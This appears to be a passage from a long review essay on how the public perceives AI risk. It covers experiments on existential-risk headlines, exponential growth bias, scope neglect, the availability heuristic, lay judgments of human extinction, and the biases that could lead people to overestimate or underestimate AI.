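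Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict, but the drop fell just short of statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. It did not recur in the third and largest experiment, where the estimate was slightly positive.

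In every group, participants thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. They rated the two kinds of harm about equal in impact, which is strange if they were thinking of extinction. The scale may not have gone high enough to separate the two, or participants may not have taken the question literally.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people forget about bias or lost jobs. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of news coverage, and almost no evidence about how ministers spend their time or how foundations divide their grants. Participants can rate both kinds of harm highly, but a foundation that spends money on one has less for the other. To test the claim about funding, researchers would have to trace where new money for AI safety came from. The critics would have a case if the donors would otherwise have funded work on discrimination.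 But if they would otherwise have funded pandemic prevention, the money would have been diverted from work on another global danger.

Campaigners may talk about present harms because they expect the public to respond more to them. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organizations that want stronger AI governance, argue that warnings of extinction haven't produced lasting public engagement. They cite evidence that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health.

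## Experiments on why people may misjudge computing's importance

If warnings about AI don't hold people's attention, one possible reason is that people misjudge what AI could do. Psychologists have documented several errors that could make people underestimate a fast-growing technology or a catastrophe that has never happened. They studied nearly all of these errors using other subjects, such as loans, epidemics and seabirds, so applying the results to AI is an extrapolation. Other well-documented errors would lead people to overestimate AI.

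### Exponential growth

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by a constant percentage. People notice how much a quantity gains at each step but overlook that the gains keep getting larger.

Suppose a quantity doubles every four months, a little slower than the pace Redwood Research reported for the length of software tasks that AI could complete in 2025. After two years it has doubled six times and is 64 times its original size. Someone who sees the first doubling and assumes the quantity will keep growing by the same amount every four months expects it to be only 7 times its original size. After eight months the two predictions are still close, at 4 times and 3 times, so early results give little warning of the error.

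Wagenaar and Sagaria published the best-known experiment in 1975. They gave people the values of an index in five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked them to predict its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the correct answer is 22,026. Nine in ten participants predicted less than half of that.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, describe the pattern with a formula. When a quantity multiplies by e^b at each step, people answer as if it multiplied by αe^(βb). For most people β was about 0.2 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. The index has b = 1, so someone with α = 1 and β = 0.2 would multiply 148 by about 1.22 each year and predict roughly 400, which is even further below the true value than the 613 given by a straight line through the last two values.

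Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls the 1975 study "seriously flawed" and complains that researchers kept citing it for decades without checking it. But the bias also appears in later experiments with other designs. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. The participants extended straight lines accurately but underestimated exponential curves when the data were noisy. Levy and Tasoff (2016), in *Exponential-growth bias and lifecycle consumption*, paid a representative sample of Americans for accurate answers, and about a third still appeared to ignore compounding completely. Wagenaar and Timmers, in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, found that longer series don't help either.

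The bias also seems to matter outside the laboratory. Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance*, found that more biased American households borrowed more and saved less than otherwise similar ones. This is a correlation, and some of these households may have preferred to spend now. But the more biased households also benefited more from financial advice, which suggests that mistakes explain at least part of the difference.

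The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test the bias on a danger that was growing as they worked. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. They guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so they underestimated the growth over the period, by 45.7%. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, which Lammers and colleagues link to President Trump's statements at the time.

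In the third experiment, everyone learned the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days. Some participants then estimated the number 15 days later in a single step, while others first made estimates for four dates in between. Those who worked in steps gave final estimates 2.7 times as high and were more willing to support a lockdown. In the second experiment, a three-sentence warning about the bias only partly corrected people's guesses.

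The way researchers present growth greatly affects how accurately people estimate it. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students falling series instead of rising ones, the most accurate quarter of the students predicted correctly. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people made much better estimates when a graph had a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height. *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* reports that stating growth as doubling times led to less bias than stating it as daily growth rates. Knowing about the bias did not prevent it, as between 83% and 91% of the participants who estimated case numbers expected other people to guess too low but still guessed too low themselves.

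AI researchers usually report trends as doubling times and plot them on logarithmic scales. People who study those charts may be less prone to the bias than people who notice only that this year's chatbot is somewhat better than last year's, but this is a guess based on experiments about epidemics. No published experiment appears to have asked lay people to continue a series of AI results. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found that AI researchers and the public made similar forecasts about when AI might have subjective experiences, but the participants had no data to extend, and nobody yet knows the right answer.

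The LEAP panel's spring 2026 forecasts of AI's 80% time horizon come closer to a test. The horizon was then 1.5 hours. If it had doubled in the previous three and a half months and kept doubling at that rate, it would reach about eight hours by the end of the year. A straight line through that last doubling would reach about 3.3 hours, close to the median forecasts of the public (3 hours) and the experts (3.4 hours). But both groups may simply have expected progress to slow.

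Writers who apply the bias to AI have mostly asserted that it applies without testing whether it does. The Foundation for American Innovation's *empiricists vs extrapolators* attributes repeated underestimates of AI progress to "exponential blindness". *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. It extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and projects systems about 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4, though it adds that the trend may not hold for real-world tasks. It is also unclear what "5,000 times more capable" would mean, because task length can be measured but there is no unit for capability in general.

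The experiments also treat continued exponential growth as the right answer, which it often isn't. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, note that most real growth eventually meets limits, so a curve that levels off may describe the long run better. If the quantity in the example stopped growing after one year, it would end up at 8 times its starting size. The straight-line prediction of 7-fold growth would then be nearly right, and the exponential prediction of 64-fold growth would be 8 times the actual figure.

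### Scope neglect

Scope neglect is the tendency for concern to grow far less than the number of people affected. People seem to respond to an image, such as one frightened person or one bird covered in oil, and the image stays the same when the number changes. In a study from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups how much they would pay to keep 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88.

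Household budgets are limited, so people need not pay a hundred times as much to save a hundred times as many birds, but an almost flat response suggests that they hardly used the number at all. *Cognitive Biases*, a set of course notes on forecasting, gives a similar example in which a governor spends public money, and says that the amount should rise in proportion to the number of birds. The notes make an exception for numbers so large that the species might die out, because someone who cares about the species would then have reason to pay more than the proportional amount.

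Human extinction is a case of this kind, because the last deaths also end humanity's future. Someone affected by scope neglect would see little difference between a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity and one that killed everyone. The superforecasters thought AI was more likely than nuclear war to kill everyone but less likely to cause a catastrophe, so scope neglect could lead people to undervalue work on AI. It would also lead them to undervalue work on the worst engineered pandemics, so it explains neglect of extinction in general better than neglect of AI in particular.

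### Dangers without remembered examples

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people listened to lists of men's and women's names in which the names of one sex were more famous but slightly fewer. Of 99 people asked which sex had more names on the list, 80 wrongly chose the one with the more famous names.

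*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) mentions an argument that people overlook new kinds of risk because they judge dangers by how easily they can recall examples. The same argument applies to major catastrophes, which are too rare for anyone to remember many. People remember COVID-19 and have seen pictures of Hiroshima, but AI has caused no comparable disaster for them to recall.

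This explanation is plausible, but experiments on lists of names don't test it, and for AI the bias could work in either direction. Films have given people vivid images of hostile machines, which might make an AI catastrophe seem more likely than the evidence warrants. The attack on Hugging Face also gave people a real incident to remember. If availability matters a great deal, concern should rise quickly after such incidents and fade as people forget them, even if experts' estimates stay the same. Researchers could check this by repeating a poll every month.

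### How people judge human extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills nearly everyone, and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater, because only the second would end humanity's future.

Schubert and colleagues tested this by asking 1,251 British participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. Most ranked them in that order, from best to worst. Those participants then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100% dead. In the basic version, only 23% chose the second. The researchers gave other participants altered versions and repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The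 table shows the share who thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater.

| Version | British participants | American participants |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe kills zebras, not people | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile but don't die | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Any survivors' descendants have a very long and excellent future | 77% | 67% |

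Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and often don't think about the long term unless someone mentions it. The zebra version supports this, because people presumably feel less for the individual animals and so pay more attention to the species. The sterilization version is weaker support because its effect was not statistically significant among American participants. The reminder may also have worked partly by hinting at the answer the researchers wanted.

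The majority's answer needn't be a mistake. Someone who counts only people now alive should judge the first step four times as bad as the second, because it kills four times as many. Even after the reminder, half of the British participants and most of the Americans still held the majority view, so at least some of them probably disagree with Parfit about values. The experiment didn't mention AI or any other cause.

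People want to prevent extinction, but they also want many other things. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies from 2022 to 2024. Of 185 Americans asked only about extinction, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be society's very highest priority. Another 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues. It came sixth on average, ahead of only transport and car crashes and below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order.

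People don't seem to rank it low because they think extinction is very unlikely. The median estimate of the chance of extinction in the next 100 years was 5% among Americans and 15% among 143 Chinese participants. The experts in the 2022 tournament estimated 6% by 2100. But the typical American thought the chance would have to reach 30% before extinction deserved to be the top priority, and the typical Chinese participant said 40%.

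Coleman and colleagues tried two ways of changing people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, they had some participants first consider a risk to a city of one million people, to help them notice how much larger extinction is. This lowered the median chance of extinction that participants required from 20% to 9.5%. But these participants still gave extinction about the same priority relative to healthcare, education and other issues as the other participants did.

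In another experiment, with 568 Americans, some participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply an event's probability by the harm it would do. Most of them passed the practice exercises, but the training didn't affect their priorities. It did lower their median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12% to 5%, so more people than before thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

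These results make it harder to blame public indifference on errors in arithmetic. Coleman and colleagues suggest that people's priorities may be fairly fixed, and acknowledge that many may care more about present suffering than about humanity's future. Their questions named AI only as one example of a possible cause of extinction, alongside nuclear war, asteroids and engineered pandemics, so the results don't show how people judge extinction from AI in particular, or whether the incidents of 2026 changed anyone's mind.

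### Explanations that rest on argument

Max Roser, who founded the website Our World in Data, has suggested that people find it hard to take very powerful AI seriously because they know the idea from science fiction. Someone who has seen many films about rebellious robots may put a sober warning in the same category. This probably happens, since critics often dismiss AI risk as science fiction without saying which step in the argument is wrong. But the same films could make people more afraid of AI, as the availability heuristic predicts. An experimenter could give everyone the same warning, mention a film in half the copies, and compare how seriously the two groups took it.

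Another explanation is that people raise their standards whenever a machine meets them. Finding the fastest route across a city and reading handwriting were once research problems in AI, but most people now think of them as ordinary software. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is often credited with saying that intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. People who think this way could watch AI advance for decades without feeling that it had achieved much.

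Raising a standard can also be reasonable. People may have chosen a task as a test of intelligence because only intelligent people could do it, then learned that a machine could do it by a much narrower method. The machine's success then shows that the test was poor. To distinguish learning from making excuses, people could write down before a test what they would conclude if a machine passed. Few do this. It would help with enthusiasts too, because they can also pick a new favourite test when a success turns out to change little.

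Computing may also be easy to overlook because its effects are so widespread. A war has a start date and a death toll that historians can count, but no date marks when computers changed how people find work, meet their partners or follow politics. As Solow complained, for a long time the changes hardly appeared in productivity statistics. The gradual AI catastrophe that Kasirzadeh describes would be hard to notice for the same reason. But a small effect would be equally hard to notice. Researchers can only tell a large, widespread effect from a small one by measuring it, for example by comparing places that adopted a technology early with places that adopted it late.

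### Why people might overestimate AI

Adding detail to a story makes it less probable, because more things have to be true, but often makes it more convincing. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters about the coming year. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would then suspend relations. The first group's average answer was 0.14%, and the second group's was 0.47%. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, since relations are suspended whenever both events happen, but the invasion supplied a reason for the break.

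Scenarios about AI, such as *AI 2027*, contain far more detail than that. Modest doubts about each step add up, as they do for the four premises of the case for AI. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance, the whole story has only a 35% chance. A reader who finds every step believable may give the story a much higher probability than that. The same reader may also underestimate the chance of the ending, because it could come about in many ways that the story doesn't mention.

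No one appears to have run the Poland experiment with AI scenarios. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with alarming headlines come closest, but they can't show whether people's concern about a catastrophe was too low before they read the headlines or too high afterwards.

Commercial hype is another possible cause. Companies can attract investors and customers by promising that AI will soon transform everything, and journalists repeat the boldest promises. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025) criticizes a line of argument that it traces from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge to Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The argument treats faster computer hardware as part of a wider exponential trend in technology, assumes that this trend will continue indefinitely, and concludes that runaway growth is inevitable. The article also quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI on "Moore's Law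 for everything". (Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.)

The criticism is partly fair, because a trend in chips doesn't guarantee a similar trend in medicine or housing. Believing in endless exponential growth is the opposite of exponential growth bias, but a person could easily make both errors, underestimating next year's chips while expecting them to change everything. The article's evidence is what influential people have written, though, so it can't show how much their claims affected anyone else. Hype may even lead some people to underestimate AI, if they tire of exaggerated advertisements and stop believing well-supported claims too.

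The computer scientist Cal Newport has argued that some people who work on AI risk spent so many years working out what would follow if superintelligence existed that they stopped treating its existence as an assumption. Their friendships, careers and sense of purpose may also depend on the danger being real, so they might examine a reassuring argument much more critically than an alarming one.

Schubert and colleagues also put the question about 80% and 100% deaths to people who considered existential risk the most important cause to work on. Of the 28 who answered the basic version, 86% thought the step from 80% to 100% was the greater one, compared with 23% of the British public. This doesn't show that the first group's work made them biased, because people who already thought extinction uniquely bad would be more likely to choose such work.

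Sceptics can be just as committed. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued for decades that AI research was failing, refused to answer a survey about when machines might reach human-level intelligence. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), he called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". The researchers worried that other sceptics had stayed away for the same reason, so they pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply. Three did, and all of them expected human-level AI sooner than their group's average. This is only slight evidence against the worry, because the 25 who still refused may be the sceptics.

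### Biased beliefs can still be true

Any of these explanations could be correct without settling how important AI is. The Foundation for American Innovation might be right that many sceptics can't picture exponential growth, and Newport might be right that many people who worry about AI forgot to question an assumption, but neither would make AI more or less dangerous. A salesman's prediction can come true, and a person who draws a straight line through an exponential trend will still be right if the trend levels off.

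Bias affects how much people should learn from someone else's opinion. Suppose that, on all the other evidence, there is a 30% chance that AI will transform society within 20 years, and an executive then predicts that it will. If executives would make this prediction 90% of the time when it was true and 60% of the time when it was false, the chance rises to 39% (0.27 ÷ 0.69). If they would make it 90% of the time either way, because it helps them sell their products, the chance stays at 30%. Discovering the executive's motive is therefore a reason to return to 30%, but not to go lower.
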